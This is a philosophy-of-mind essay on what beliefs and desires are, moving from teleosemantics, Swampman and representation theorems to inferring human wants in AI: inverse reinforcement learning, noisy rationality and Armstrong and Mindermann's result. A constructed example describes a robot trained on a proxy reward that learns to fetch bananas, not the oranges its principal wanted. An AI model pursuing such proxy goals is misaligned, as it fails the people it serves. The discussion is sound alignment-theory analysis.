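Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain what desires and beliefs are about by a history of selection, which may include learning as well as evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Papineau starts with desires. In his account, a desire is for whatever effect made past selection favour that type of desire. A belief helps a desire cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever must be the case for that action to satisfy the desire. For example, if selection favoured a desire because it led our ancestors to get food, it is a desire for food. If that desire and a belief send a man to the fridge, the belief is true only if there is food in the fridge.

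This formula, applied mechanically, makes everyone's actions sensible. If the woman lies down on the grass because she wants to stay dry, the belief guiding her must be true only if lying down would keep her dry. This interpretation is as charitable as any of Davidson's. Papineau could reply that a belief gets its truth condition from the history of its type, which one odd action doesn't change. But he must then explain which past occasions count, and the obvious answer is those on which acting on the belief succeeded.

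The theory also has trouble with new wants. If somebody wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, that want probably has no history of selection. Papineau can say that it is made up of older concepts, such as tree and carrot, but critics ask why the belief about the fridge isn't made up of older concepts too. People also don't always want the outcome that made selection favour their wants. They may want sex without wanting babies, and Christiano's warning about reproductive fitness rests on a similar gap.

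### Frogs, flies and red flowers

Selection can also leave it unclear what a state is about. A frog will shoot out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. If the state in its visual system represents flies, the frog makes a mistake when it swallows a pellet, but if the state represents small, dark, moving things, it doesn't. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which of these the state represents, because if all the small, dark, moving things in a pond are flies, snapping at small, dark, moving things is as useful as snapping at flies.

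Naturalists usually reply that selection favours a trait only for effects that helped to preserve it. A heart pumps and thumps, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive. This excludes side effects, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because responding to small, dark, moving things is how frogs got food. Naturalists therefore add other rules. Millikan looks at the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system fed the frog only when there was food in front of it, so she concludes that the state represents frog food. Karen Neander looks at what the visual system can respond to. No frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured that sensitivity, and she concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving.

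*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* holds that naturalists have not yet dealt satisfactorily with the problem of indeterminate content. Karl Bergman suggests accepting that some representations have indeterminate content, just as some words are vague, and argues that the indeterminacy need not spread to beliefs and desires. He may well be right, since a woman who wants oranges will put down a painted ball once she notices what it is, while nothing a frog does distinguishes flies from pellets so clearly. But this evidence depends on how her want interacts with her other attitudes, which is the pattern Davidson described.

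Some naturalists go further and use rationality to determine a mental state's content. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, whose predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see something red, such as the sunrise or flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, and the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks these kimu want to see red and may know nothing about snorf. They would eagerly approach a red flag even if it were planted among the snorf.

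On Millikan's theory, however, the state represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made the state useful. Carolyn Price defends this with an interpreter's argument. She says that attributions of content should rationalise behaviour, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than watching a sunrise. But under Neander's rule the state represents red, regardless of which reason would be better, so a theory based on selection doesn't have to rely on Price's argument.

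### Whether functions bring norms back

When defenders of these theories use normative-sounding words like "function" and "normal", they usually mean only that malfunction is possible. For example, Joe's pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even when it can't secrete any, because past glands were selected for secreting it. These defenders deny that any "ought" follows from this without a further premise. Millikan's "Normal" conditions are those that explain past successes, not those that usually hold. Other philosophers use statistics and call a part's functioning abnormal if it is atypical.

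Jacob (2001), in *Is meaning intrinsically normative?*, borrows a comparison between killing and murder from Dretske. A killing often has legal consequences but, unlike a murder, could happen in a world without laws. Many naturalists would say that attitudes are like killings in that they could exist without norms. Jacob is a naturalist but disagrees, because he thinks the concept of a dog is correctly applied only to dogs, whatever our goals. He derives such norms from biological functions and accepts that a heart that doesn't pump fails to do what it ought to do.

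One might object that a norm of this kind isn't really a norm, because nobody can knowingly violate it. Jacob answers that an adding machine ought to produce a particular number, although it has no access to the rules of addition. But this "ought" may only distinguish the machine's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and Papineau's remark about knuckles applies to the heart.

A normativist can reply that functions supply the wrong standard. Engel (2000), in *Wherein Lies the Normative Dimension in Meaning and Mental Content?*, quotes John McDowell's view that we make attitudes intelligible by showing that they are roughly as they rationally ought to be, which differs from showing that they are an instance of what generally happens. A history of human wants may explain why the woman hates getting wet, but it doesn't show that taking an umbrella was sensible. The functional and rational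 standards can conflict, as they did for Stich's animal, whose many false beliefs about poisonous food helped it survive.

This is a good objection to treating biological functions as norms of reason, but a weaker one to naturalism about wants. A naturalist can use history to establish what the woman wants and believes, and then ask separately whether taking the umbrella was sensible. Engel gives the example of a thermometer, which must be capable of being accurate or inaccurate, but which we can still describe in purely factual terms.

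### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined an exact physical duplicate of himself, Swampman, forming by accident in a swamp. Swampman walks into Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice no difference. But no process of selection or learning produced him, so he has no beliefs or wants according to theories that require such a history. Davidson's own theory has the same consequence, because it too makes thoughts depend on a person's past. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey in which this case was the main reason the author's naturalist colleagues did not accept theories based on selection or learning.

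Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman, a duplicate of a person formed by chance, has wants. He imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a duplicate of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" doesn't move with the amount of gas in the "tank". We might call the gauge broken even though nobody designed it to do anything. Millikan and Neander argue instead that intuitions can't settle what wants are. Swampman's states might resemble wants without being wants, just as a liquid could look and taste exactly like water without being water.

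Consciousness makes these replies harder to accept. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, so he is already in a state that is about something. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, denies that conscious properties make a state represent anything. On his view, states with the same conscious properties could have represented something else, or nothing at all.

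The appeal to history is convincing for kidneys but less so for wants. A diseased kidney is still a kidney even though it has lost the powers that define a healthy one. If Swampman goes to the fridge, however, supposing that he wants food predicts what he will do next as well as it would for Davidson. On the dispositional theory, he can want food from the moment he appears.

Copies of an AI system aren't swampmen, because a copy gets its structure from the original's training, not by chance. But Butlin describes a case that raises much the same issue. Engineers could train one system by reinforcement learning, then use supervised learning to train a second to imitate everything the first does. According to Butlin, only the first is an agent. He also accepts that Swampman isn't one. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* takes Swampman as a warning against theories that rely solely on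 evolution, and recommends Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes this requirement. As Butlin explains, Shea allows learning from feedback to give a state its function, so his theory can cover neural networks.

### A robot with too many wants

A constructed example shows how far these accounts can disagree. Engineers train a robot to fetch oranges from a shop:

- Reward: a camera above the till awards a point whenever there is something orange-coloured in the basket.
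- Behaviour: the oranges are always on the shelf by the window, so the robot learns to go there and take whatever is on it.
- Representation: a second network inside the robot learns to predict the points. Its only input comes from touch sensors in the basket, and it gives a high score when it detects something round.

The engineers then unplug the camera and let the robot keep learning from the second network's scores. The next morning the shop has no oranges. There are bananas by the window, carrots near the till and green apples at the back. The robot passes the carrots and the apples and takes the bananas.

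| Account | What the robot wants | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Whatever is on the window shelf | Bananas |
| Papineau's selected effects | Something orange-coloured in the basket | Carrots |
| Butlin's learning history | Points from the camera | Carrots, if the camera were still on |
| Schroeder's reward-based learning | Something round in the basket | Apples |

None of the accounts implies that the robot wants oranges. Whether something was an orange made no difference to the camera, just as thumping made no difference to the survival of hearts. A defender of the dispositional theory could still say that the robot wants oranges and believes that bananas are oranges. To test this, the engineers could put an orange in plain view on another shelf. If the robot's visual system registers the difference and the robot goes to the window anyway, that interpretation is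 hard to maintain.

The last row also depends on Neander's rule. Under that rule, the second network's state represents roundness because touch sensors can't detect colour. Millikan might say that it represents something orange-coloured, because that is what made its predictions useful. Schroeder's theory would then give the same result as Papineau's for the carrots.

Every row states a fact about the robot that the engineers could establish, so the disagreement doesn't show that wants depend on an interpreter. Which fact matters depends on what the engineers want to know. They can use the robot's dispositions to predict tomorrow's shopping, and the scores that drive its learning to predict that it will switch to apples once it has happened to bring some home. But "Is it trying to do what H wants?" has no single answer until somebody chooses a theory of trying. On Christiano's de dicto reading,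 however, the answer is no on all four accounts, because none of the aims they attribute to the robot is about H.

### Language models

Language models first learn to predict the next word in existing texts. During this training, their outputs don't affect the inputs that follow, so Butlin concludes that models with no further training aren't agents. Developers often then train them with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. This further training arguably meets Butlin's condition, because each word of an answer becomes part of the input for the next one and the reward depends on the whole answer.

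*AI Wellbeing (2025)* considers language agents, which combine a language model with beliefs, plans and goals written in ordinary English. It argues that many accounts of belief and desire, including Fodor's, imply that these agents can have both. On Fodor's account, thinking takes place in an inner language, which for language agents would be English. The paper acknowledges, however, that functionalism doesn't settle the question until the functional role is specified. If the role comes from everyday psychology, language agents seem to fit it almost by design. If it comes from the scientific study of human minds, they may not, because their internal workings are so different from ours.

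Theories based on selection raise the further question of whether a model that learns from text has states about oranges or only about the word "orange". According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World (2026)*, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that an inner state about a thing must carry information about it and have a selection history that gives it the function of doing so. They don't think direct contact with the world is necessary. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current models have trouble meeting the history requirement. On its account, training on text gives their states the function of representing which words occur together, and fine-tuning then redirects these states towards what people believe.

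If that is right, a model fine-tuned on people's judgements may aim at what people believe H wants rather than at what H actually wants. It would behave the same way with either aim as long as those people were right about H. If they mistakenly thought that H liked apples, the model would bring apples, but unlike Christiano's assistant, it would not have failed at what it was trying to do.

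## What choices reveal about beliefs and desires

Most naturalist accounts use a creature's past or inner workings to determine what it wants. Some philosophers and economists have hoped that its choices alone might be enough. This is difficult because a choice depends on both beliefs and desires.

Suppose the bother of carrying an umbrella counts as 1 for the woman, on some scale of how much things matter to her, and that the umbrella keeps her completely dry. If she gives rain a 0.2 chance and a soaking counts as 10, the umbrella spares her 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If she gives rain a 0.5 chance and a soaking counts as only 4, it spares her 0.5 × 4 = 2. She takes the umbrella in both cases, because 2 is more than the bother of carrying it. Her neighbour can't tell from her choice whether she doubts that it will rain but hates getting wet, or half expects rain and minds it less. Finding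 out the most she would put up with to have the umbrella doesn't help, because that is 2 in both cases.

Bets might separate her beliefs from her desires. The neighbour could let her choose between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if one ticket, drawn fairly from ten, is either of two chosen in advance. If she doesn't care which bet she gets, she presumably gives rain a 0.2 chance. But this works only if the prize is worth as much to her when it rains as when it doesn't. If the prize is a new umbrella, she may prefer the bet on rain even though she thinks rain is unlikely.

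### What a representation theorem says

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and the American statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, turned the idea about bets into mathematics. Their results are representation theorems. A typical one, as Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, state it, says that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function that represent her as maximising expected utility. The probabilities stand for how strongly she believes things, and the utilities for how much she wants them. Schwarz, in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, gives the formula for expected utility in the form that the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey used:

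EU(A) = Σ P(w | A) × U(w)

Here A is an act, each w is a complete way the world might be, P(w | A) is how probable the agent considers w if she does A, and U(w) is how good she considers w. An agent maximises expected utility when she chooses an act for which this sum is highest.

The axioms concern only preferences. One is transitivity, a familiar norm that rules out circular preferences. Another is completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness looks less like a norm of rationality, since it isn't obviously unreasonable to have no view on whether a career in law would be better than one in music. Other axioms are there mainly to make the proof work. Savage's theorem, for instance, requires an act for every way of pairing states of the world with outcomes. The theorem then yields exactly one probability function, and a utility function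 that is fixed except for its zero and its unit, the two things that differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem in the 1960s, assumes less about acts and determines less. If we set the utility of a certainty to 0, any pair P and U that fits someone's preferences has rivals that fit them equally well:

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + kU(X))

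U′(X) = U(X) × (1 + k) / (1 + kU(X))

The constant k can take any value that keeps the probabilities positive and the order of the utilities unchanged. Suppose the woman cares only about tomorrow's weather. With k = 0.5, the formulas turn the first interpretation below into the second:

| | Sunshine | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| First: utility | 1 | 0 | −1 |
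| Second: probability | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Second: utility | 1 | 0 | −3 |

On the second interpretation, she thinks rain is half as likely and minds it three times as much. Both interpretations rank every possible piece of news about the weather in the same order, including news such as "sunshine or cloud". But on the first she thinks cloud is more likely than sunshine, and on the second she thinks it is less likely. We could tell the two explanations of the umbrella apart by observing a few more choices, but these two interpretations agree on everything that counts as a preference in the theory. If we add bets to the example, we can fit them to the second interpretation by supposing that she values a prize less on days that are already good.

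The rivals would be ruled out if there were no limit to how good or bad she could find things, because any k other than 0 would then make some probability negative. But it would be odd if a person needed unlimited desires to have definite beliefs.

### Lewis's problem

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, wants and means. Lewis assumes we know the mass and charge of every particle in Karl, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. From this we have to work out his beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and the meanings of his sentences.

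According to Lewis's Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, we should attribute beliefs and desires that make it a good thing for his arm to go up then. In Lewis's decision-theoretic version, what Karl actually does at a given moment should have an expected utility at least as high as any alternative, given the beliefs and desires we attribute to him.

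Lewis supplemented this with a Principle of Charity, according to which Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis meant that some shared method of learning from experience should lead to roughly our beliefs, given our evidence, and to roughly Karl's beliefs, given his. We should also share some underlying system of basic values with Karl.

Lewis was drawn to decision theory because he thought it set out systematically "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". It also seemed to make interpretation depend less on the interpreter's taste. Three people who interpret Karl charitably may each find him reasonable in a different way, but a theorem could in principle require them all to agree.

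Davidson's interpreter doesn't know what the speaker's words mean. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) proposed decision theory as a model for interpreting speech and belief together. He later rejected Ramsey's method because it relies on offering the speaker bets, which the interpreter would have to describe in words she understands. Jeffrey's theory requires only preferences among propositions, and Davidson replaced these with the speaker's preferences about which of her own sentences are true. He argued that the pattern of these preferences would reveal which of her words means "not both", from which the interpreter can define "not", "and" and "or". The interpreter could then use Jeffrey's theory to work out how strongly she believed each sentence, and interpret the rest of her words by assuming that most of her beliefs are true. This method would identify her meanings, beliefs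 and desires, starting from her preferences alone.

### A trilemma for the interpreter

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that no existing theorem can do this job. They assume that there is a fact about what a person, whom they call Karla, believes and wants, and they ask whether someone who knew only the physical facts could deduce it. They find that every theorem runs into at least one of three problems:

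1. It leaves several incompatible interpretations standing.
2. Its axioms are so demanding that ordinary people don't come close to satisfying them.
3. It relies on information that the interpreter couldn't get from the physical facts.

Jeffrey's theory has the first problem. Karla may think that a successful career and snow in Copenhagen are more likely together than a successful career and snow in London. Her preferences are compatible with the opposite opinion, just as the woman's are compatible with either opinion about sunshine and cloud. For Davidson, this also creates a problem for interpreting language. Suppose that holding a sentence true means giving it a probability of at least about 0.5. One interpretation has Karla giving the Copenhagen sentence 0.6 and the London sentence 0.4, and another reverses the numbers. The interpreter then doesn't know which of the two sentences she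 holds true, so he can't begin to look for meanings that would make her mostly right.

Savage's theorem avoids this by adding axioms, but these raise the second problem. His requirement about acts implies that, for every outcome, some act produces it whatever the world is like. If Karla thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everybody, there would have to be something she could do that had the same consequence whether or not it struck. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have since shown that two such "constant acts" are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even these may be impossible, both in fact and in Karla's opinion. It is hard to believe that she needs preferences about impossible acts before she can want a cup of tea. Savage's theory also has the third problem, because a theorist draws up the list of acts and outcomes, and we can't tell from the physical facts whether Karla would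 divide things up in the same way.

Two further proposals add to Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions a person is more confident of, without deriving them from her preferences. That settles whether Karla thinks Copenhagen likelier than London, but only by giving the interpreter part of what he was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences among conditionals. For example, someone might prefer to learn that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine than to learn that if there is beef there will be beer. If an interpreter offered Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, her choice would reveal which dinner she prefers, but no choice between dinners would reveal which conditional she would rather have true.

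Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't rule out a successful future theorem, but they think one is unlikely because its axioms would have to be weak enough for everyone with attitudes to satisfy and strong enough to determine what those attitudes are. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to deduce exact beliefs and desires from choices. Davidson might accept the remaining indeterminacy, which he compared to the choice between temperature scales. But that comparison understates the indeterminacy, since whether someone thinks sunshine is more likely than cloud is not a matter of units. Still, the trilemma doesn't refute the constitutive reading, because Karla might have to be fairly coherent to have any attitudes, even if her coherence didn't determine which ones she had.

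### Being representable as a believer

Even a theorem that did yield a single interpretation would not show that the agent has the beliefs and desires it attributes. Meacham and Weisberg point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose choices maximise expected utility, exchanges his beliefs and desires for those of his enemy Moriarty but keeps all his old preferences. The theorem would represent him exactly as before, with beliefs and desires he no longer has.

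"Unique" means that only one set of *probabilities* could underlie a person's preferences if she maximises expected utility. Degrees of belief that aren't probabilities could produce the same preferences. Suppose that instead of a probability p, someone had a degree of confidence equal to 1/(1 − p) − 2, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 8 when p is 0.9. Since the new numbers rise whenever the old ones do, she could still prefer to stake a prize on whatever she was more confident of, and so choose the same bets. Lyle Zynda has suggested that such differences are only notation, and that the only real fact is which of two things a person thinks more likely. Meacham and Weisberg answer that it also matters *how much* more likely she thinks it, for instance in explaining why she decides instantly between some bets and hesitates over others.

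An interpretationist will probably say that the story about Holmes is impossible, because having certain beliefs and desires just is having preferences that they represent. Meacham and Weisberg reply with a dilemma. If this is a claim about the beliefs and desires that people actually have, the evidence is against it. People regularly violate the axioms in experiments, and beliefs are connected with much besides preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. If the claim instead defines new technical terms, it can't be false, but most of us have no "beliefs" or "desires" in the new sense, because our preferences don't satisfy the axioms.

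The dilemma works against anyone who makes satisfying the exact axioms a condition of having attitudes. Someone who requires only a rough fit can escape it. Against that version, Meacham and Weisberg mainly object that other theories of choice fit people better and that the rough truths were already familiar. An interpretationist could accept both points, because he needs a person's beliefs and desires to make sense of most of what that person does, but doesn't need the best formula for this to be Savage's.

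### Whether Lewis needed the theorems

Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis against critics who, in Elliott's view, have the wrong theory in mind. On Elliott's reading, Lewis held that everyday psychology defines beliefs and desires by their typical causes and effects, not that preferences alone determine them. A state counts as a certain set of beliefs and desires if it plays the corresponding role well enough, and that role includes how the state arises from evidence and how it would change with more evidence. Karl, for example, may be afraid of clowns because he would run if he saw a red nose, even if he never sees one.

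The role is also the one the state plays in people generally, not only in Karl. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had first stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". Karl might believe he is a fool, although this isn't the best explanation of his behaviour, because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in other human beings. Lewis is therefore a naturalist in the sense used here, though he takes the causal roles of attitudes to be largely rational.

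Elliott also distinguishes Jeffrey's decision theory from Bolker's theorem about it. To fit the theory, Karl needs preferences that at least one pair of probabilities and utilities could produce. Satisfying the theorem's axioms requires much more, including preferences over infinitely many propositions. Lewis's account does not require Karl to meet this stronger condition.

Even if Karl were ideally rational, his choices might not reveal his preferences. He is cycling along a two-lane path and sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, but he also prefers carrying on and letting the other cyclist go round him to stopping. To check that he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But if he found that he couldn't, he might conclude that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. He would then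 be acting on a new belief, so his choice wouldn't reveal the preference he has now.

Lewis in fact argued that even evidence and choices together leave attitudes badly underdetermined. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, works through the argument with numbers. Take three possible worlds that don't differ in anything Karl could ever do or observe. They might differ only in the colour of emeralds that nobody will ever see:

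| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| First: utility | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Second: probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Second: utility | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

In both interpretations, the probabilities of the three worlds add up to 0.6, with the rest going to worlds outside the group, and the group's average utility, weighted by probability, is 7. Nothing Karl does or sees could separate these worlds, so none of his choices, whatever evidence he gets, would favour one interpretation over the other. Yet in the second interpretation he is certain that he isn't in world 3, which is the most likely of the three in the first.

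Lewis's remedy was to rule out beliefs and desires with unreasonable contents. We shouldn't interpret Karl as expecting unseen emeralds to be blue when every one he has seen was green, or as having a basic craving for a saucer of mud. The same remedy might decide between the two interpretations of the woman who cares about the weather. If three days in ten have been sunny all her life, it is more reasonable to interpret her as giving sunshine a probability of 0.3 than 0.45. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter must already know how she understood her evidence and what she believed beforehand to apply such a test. Elliott answers that the interpreter can work out all of these together, since each constrains the others.

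That fairly answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that there will be only one solution. Lewis conjectured, without proof, that any interpretation that satisfied his principles perfectly would be the only one to do so, and he only sketched what counts as reasonable. So on Elliott's reading, Lewis doesn't need the theorems, but he has to rely more on charity, which decision theory was supposed to make precise.

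### Description, condition or advice

In a 1981 letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis said that decision theory describes one aspect of what an ideally rational agent would do. He added that people somehow manage to approximate this, and that the theory perhaps advises them to approximate it a bit better, though he would "play this down". These are three possible uses for the axioms, which don't serve all of them equally well.

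People do not satisfy the axioms exactly, and they do not need to in order to have attitudes. Davidson's tenant, for example, has circular preferences among houses but still wants somewhere to live. Lewis set a weaker condition. He held that in everyday psychology we first sort people's conduct into more and less rational, a distinction he explicitly called descriptive, and then predict that people will show a small degree of rationality. He thus accepts the constitutive reading without the normative one.

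Advising people to satisfy the axioms has a point only if they can fail to do so. If having preferences required satisfying the axioms, nobody with preferences would need the advice. If it required only some coherence, the advice could still have a point, since someone could be coherent enough to have wants and still have reason to be more coherent. But the theorems don't supply that reason, because they start from preferences that already satisfy the axioms. Anyone who thinks people *ought* to satisfy the axioms needs a separate argument.

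Even with such an argument, the theorems wouldn't establish the norm one might expect, that people ought to take the means to their ends. Meacham and Weisberg describe a man called Jones who wants nothing more than to drink a glass of old whisky, but pours it down the sink. If he only has to make choices that *could* have come from somebody who maximises expected utility, he has done nothing wrong, because a puritan might make the same choices. To criticise Jones, we have to say that he ought to act on the desires he actually has, and we can apply that norm to him only if we have evidence besides his choices that he wanted the whisky.

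## Inferring the wants of people who make mistakes

Everybody sometimes underestimates a job or forgets an umbrella. Representation theorems assume that choices already satisfy the axioms, so they are little help to an AI system that has to find out what people who make such mistakes want. Computer scientists have instead tried modelling how people choose, including their mistakes, and using the model to infer what people want from how they behave.

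### From behaviour to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function and the system learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour serves. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem formally in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they did so because they thought reinforcement learning might explain how people and animals learn, and because they wanted to obtain reward functions for machines by watching someone already good at a task.

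These motives call for different standards, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer who wants a car to drive like a good driver needn't care what the driver wanted, as long as the car drives well, but an assistant trying to do what H wants has to infer the reward function correctly.

The simplest assumption is that the person's behaviour is optimal. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, even then, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, if every action earned the same reward, any behaviour would be optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what the person prefers. Observing the person in other situations removes some of the rest. A woman who carries her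 umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry or just like carrying it, and her neighbour can find out by watching her on a sunny day. To identify rewards exactly, an observer needs to know something about them in advance. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is enough to know one way of behaving that would earn the person zero reward on average in every situation.

### The noisily rational model

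Since people aren't optimal, most researchers assume that they choose better options more often than worse ones. On the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person takes action a is

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b)),

where V(a) is the value of the action to her, including what it leads to later, and the sum runs over all the actions b open to her. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If it is very large, she almost always takes the best one, and if it is 0, she chooses at random. If it is negative, she tends to take the worse one.

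For two options A and B, the formula gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (V(A) − V(B))).

Suppose H chooses oranges over apples on 73 per cent of trips to the shop. The ratio is 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, which is roughly exp(1). So β times the difference in value must be 1, and several explanations fit:

| β | Value of oranges minus value of apples | What H is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fairly careful, with a mild preference for oranges |
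| 0.5 | 2 | More careless, with a stronger preference for oranges |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers apples but tends to choose against this preference |

Watching H for another year would measure the 73 per cent more precisely but would not separate the three explanations. The top two rows differ only in units if β is the same for all of H's choices, but it may not be. Suppose H also chooses pears over plums 88 per cent of the time, which makes the product 2. If β is constant, H's preference for pears over plums is twice as strong as the one for oranges over apples. If H is instead twice as attentive when choosing between pears and plums, so that β doubles, the two preferences are equally strong.

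The bottom row is more worrying, because an assistant that accepted it would bring H apples. Researchers exclude it by requiring β to be positive. This assumes that people do better than chance at getting what they want, and H's choices cannot confirm that assumption.

The model also treats mistakes as random, although people repeat many of their mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, as people usually do. But the noisily rational model gives no reason to prefer this explanation to the opposite one, that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later than she did.

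### Every reward function fits

One might hope to solve the problem by learning people's biases from their behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't tell us both what people want and how they go wrong. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the function that turns rewards into behaviour, with all the person's biases. A pair of these is compatible with the person's behaviour π if

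p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and how the world would respond. Watching the person further or asking them questions would therefore add nothing, since their answers are part of the behaviour the observer already knows. Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, take a planner that produces the behaviour π regardless of the reward function it receives.

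Acting cautiously could not protect an assistant either. Regret is the difference between the most reward an assistant could have earned and the reward its actions did earn. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the greatest regret possible. If every reward function is still a candidate, the assistant can't rule that one out.

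Results like these usually depend on treating every explanation as equally good. Scientists don't do that, since they prefer simpler explanations. The main contribution of the paper is to show that this preference doesn't help here. Four of the pairs it considers look like this when we apply them to the woman with the umbrella:

| Planner | Reward function | What this says about her |
|---|---|---|
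| Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and acts as she does anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | At every moment, she wants only to do what she is doing |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and always does what she hates most |
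| The reasonable planner, reversed | The reasonable reward function, with every sign changed | She longs to get wet, and is as bad at it as she seems good at staying dry |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the top three "degenerate". The bottom pair works because reversing a planner means feeding it the negative of whatever reward function it receives, so two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

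To compare the simplicity of these pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the behaviour if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
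2. A program for the behaviour becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs if we add another short instruction, such as "give 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else".
3. So K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair (p, R), where c is the length of the added instructions.

The sign-flipped pair is about as simple as the reasonable one, since a program needs only a few symbols to insert two minus signs. This depends on the programming language. In any ordinary language c is small, but someone could design one in which the single character "0" stood for the reasonable pair and everything else took millions of characters.

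### What the theorem leaves to argument

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. They only conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex, and they give informal arguments for it. One is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of detail about biases. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A second is that people disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about a puzzle when they heard arguments for another answer. Finally, nobody has found a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour, although philosophers and economists have long looked for one.

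The first of these is weaker than it looks. A complete record of what someone would do already includes what she would pay for chocolate after thinking of any given number. Extra information is needed in the reasonable pair only to identify which part of this is bias, and for that Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the disagreements. The shortest program for human behaviour might well combine something like wants with something like a planner, rather than being a bare list of responses, just as the shortest description of Dennett's chess-playing grid of cells mentions chess. The reasonable pair would then also be close to the minimum length.

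Simplicity doesn't single out the reasonable pair whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, simplicity counts against that pair. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability weights each explanation by 2^(−K), so a pair that needed 100 more bits than a degenerate one would start out 2^100 times less probable, and no behaviour could make up the difference. If the conjecture is false, simplicity leaves a tie, and an assistant still can't use it to work out whether the woman wants to stay dry or to get wet.

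Armstrong and Mindermann's table of pairs is also a problem for the principle of charity. If the woman's planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, she is perfectly rational, because she always gets what she wants. An interpreter who cared only about coherence would have to prefer that explanation to the explanation that she wants to stay dry and occasionally forgets her umbrella. To reject it, the interpreter needs something like Lewis's rule against attributing unreasonable basic wants, such as a craving for a saucer of mud.

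### Whether the missing assumptions are "oughts"

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", where a person's behavior is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". They conclude that inferring rewards requires "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply.

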